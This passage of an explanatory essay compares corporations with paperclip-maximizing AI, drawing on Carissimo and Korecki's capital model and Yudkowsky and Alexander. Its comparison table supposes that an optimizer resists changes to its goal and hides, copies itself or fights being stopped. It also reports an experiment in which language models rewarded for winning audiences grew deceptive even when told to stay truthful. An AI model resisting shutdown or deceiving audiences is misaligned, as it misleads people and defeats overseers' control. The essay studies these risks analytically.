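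This is a thought experiment in which technology is almost unlimited and governments barely interfere. It also leaves out new firms' need for investors who expect a return, a difficulty that Dutta and Radner's model includes. But it correctly separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI does what counts as success in a company's accounts, and whether that is good for anyone.

### Why profit usually needs a buyer

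Economists since Adam Smith have argued that a baker who cares only about money still has to bake bread that people want. A company that makes paperclips is in the same position because it maximizes profit, while a paperclip-maximizing machine maximizes the number of paperclips. Suppose customers will buy 8 million paperclips a month at a penny each, and each costs half a penny to make. A company that makes 8 million has a profit of £40,000. If it makes 10 million, its profit falls to £30,000 and 2 million paperclips go unsold, so it has a reason to stop at 8 million that the machine lacks.

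Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths but says they have done a lot of good, because they compete by providing products and services. Alexander accepts that the need to please customers restrains companies, but says this restraint can fail. For example, coffee growers might discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes coffee drinkers ill. If the drinkers don't know about it and no law forbids it, growers can use it to sell more coffee even though it harms their customers.

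The restraint also protects only people who can pay. A family that drinks from the river below the plantation buys no coffee, so its illness does not appear in the grower's accounts. The buyer may also be another firm. Governments have familiar remedies for these market failures, such as safety laws and pollution taxes. The failures weaken the economists' reply, but the difference it points to remains, because a paperclip maximizer would not need customers.

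### Capital as a learning agent

*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) restates the comparison in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI with rewards. An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Its history is the list of its observations and actions so far. For any history, a rule gives the probability of each possible next action.

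In their model, capital comes in small units, like pennies. Each unit gives whoever controls it something to observe and something to do. A fisherman's boat, for example, lets him watch one stretch of water and cast one net there. Some actions produce a reward in the form of new units, which bring new observations and actions. If the fisherman's catch pays for a second boat, he can watch and fish two stretches. An agent of capital, which may be a person, a company or a country, controls a set of units and tries to maximize

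Σ *γ*^*t* *r*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the new capital gained *t* years from now and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later gains. If *γ* is 0.95, £100 next year counts as £95 today.

Carissimo and Korecki write that maximizing capital is "ill-defined for an open system". The available actions change over time. For example, a Victorian coach builder could not have planned to make aeroplanes. Some actions, such as fishing a lake until it is empty, can't be undone. Optimization therefore might never reach the maximum.

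Strictly, this shows that the best plan may be impossible to find, not that none exists. The formula suggests a stronger reason to doubt that there is one. Suppose the rewards grow by 10 per cent a year and *γ* is 0.95. Each year then adds 4.5 per cent more to the total than the year before, so the total is infinite. A plan with twice the reward every year also has an infinite total, so the formula can't rank the two. An agent that could accumulate without limit would need a deadline, or some other rule for comparing plans.

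The model's numbered propositions are conditions that a system must meet to count as capital. The tenth is that an agent of capital has the goal of increasing its capital, which makes the goal part of the definition and does not prove that anyone pursues capital as an end. The agent of capital is a role, like Marx's capitalist, so a nurse who spends her savings on a wedding doesn't refute the proposition. Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that their definition is self-referential. They do not derive any result about whether accumulators last or outcompete others, and they leave testing the model against economic history to later work.

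They also define the entropy of capital, which measures how unpredictable the next observations of all its units are. Suppose ten lorries can each go to one of two ports. If every driver tosses a coin, the entropy is 10 bits. If a manager tosses one coin for all ten, it is 1 bit. Agents can therefore lower entropy by coordinating the units they control. Entropy might be a useful measure of central control, but it would not distinguish a profit-seeking haulier from a famine relief agency that coordinates its lorries in the same way.

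Carissimo and Korecki's claim about AI is more modest than their paper's title. They separate decisions based on calculation from decisions based on qualities they think nobody can quantify, such as a person's ethical values. They say capital is artificially intelligent in proportion to the share of it that calculation directs. A video platform that uses software to choose what each viewer sees next, and sells the viewer's attention to advertisers, would have a high share. But a hospital that uses similar software to schedule operations could too, so the share measures automation rather than the pursuit of capital. Carissimo and Korecki also say that we cannot attribute intent to what such a system produces.

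### A corporation beside a single-goal optimizer

The table compares a company with the kind of machine that Bostrom and Musk describe.

| Feature | Single-goal optimizer | Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | Has one final goal by definition | Needs revenue, but its owners, managers and staff want different things |
| Keeping the objective | Has reason to resist any change to its goal | New owners or directors can change what it does |
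| Self-improvement | Might redesign its own way of thinking | Can reorganise and buy better tools, but can't redesign its employees' brains |
| Independence from its human parts | Could run without people | Needs people to work and give orders, though automation reduces this |
| Ability to be stopped | Might copy itself, hide or fight back | Owners, creditors, courts and governments can close it, though lobbying may delay them |

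Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, argues that companies outperform individuals mainly on work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing's engineers together can design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But before computers mastered Go, a company could have done little better at the game than its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from around the world who voted on their moves. Hiring more people also doesn't make any of them think faster. AISafety.info similarly describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense.

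The people inside a company also won't do just anything for it. A chief executive who had a rival murdered would personally risk prison, while the shareholders would get most of the gain. Even tobacco executives, who did great harm for profit, would presumably refuse to let the company kill them to increase production.

An AI can be dangerous without surpassing people at every task, so the comparison can still be useful even if a company isn't a superintelligence. The differences may also shrink. Stross observes that companies keep an employee only until software can do the job more efficiently. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined automated companies that endlessly mine resources to gain more resources, much like Critch's later production web. The threat of prison doesn't deter software, and its developers can copy it and speed it up. As a company replaced its managers with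 software, it would increasingly fit the middle column of the table, starting with the last three rows.

### From companies to AI

Alexander warns that anyone can find resemblances between two things if they look hard enough. He jokingly explains black holes as the invention of physicists whose departments suck up all the university's money. Mishra (2025) says in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* that Stross's analogy made him rethink how corporations and AI are related. An analogy can change how someone thinks about a subject and still be a poor basis for a forecast, so it helps to find cases where researchers can test the mechanism itself.

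El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent, with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose by 4.9 per cent, with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and social media engagement rose by 7.5 per cent, with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are increases over the original models, so they don't show how common deception was, and real audiences may be harder to fool. But the experiment is direct evidence that the coffee growers' temptation also arises when developers reward AI for pleasing an audience.

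Companies show that a system can do serious harm without malice, even when everyone inside it knows better, if it rewards success on a measure that leaves out what people care about. AI developers have good reason to expect the same problem in their systems.

The comparison gives much less reason to hope that familiar remedies will work. Kuipers (2012) calls corporations artificial agents that already live among us, and proposes defining their rights and responsibilities so that they behave as responsible members of society. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small. But laws restrain a company largely through its people, who fear fines, dismissal and prison and may refuse an order or report it to the police. A company run by software would have fewer such people, and eventually perhaps none. Governments' long record of controlling companies is therefore poor evidence that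 they could control AI in the same way.

We also can't infer from the comparison what goals an intelligent machine would have. Companies seek profit because their owners demand it, they must pay creditors, and rivals threaten to take their customers. An AI without owners, debts or rivals might have no reason to seek profit, and one that did seek it might do so as a means to another goal, such as making paperclips.
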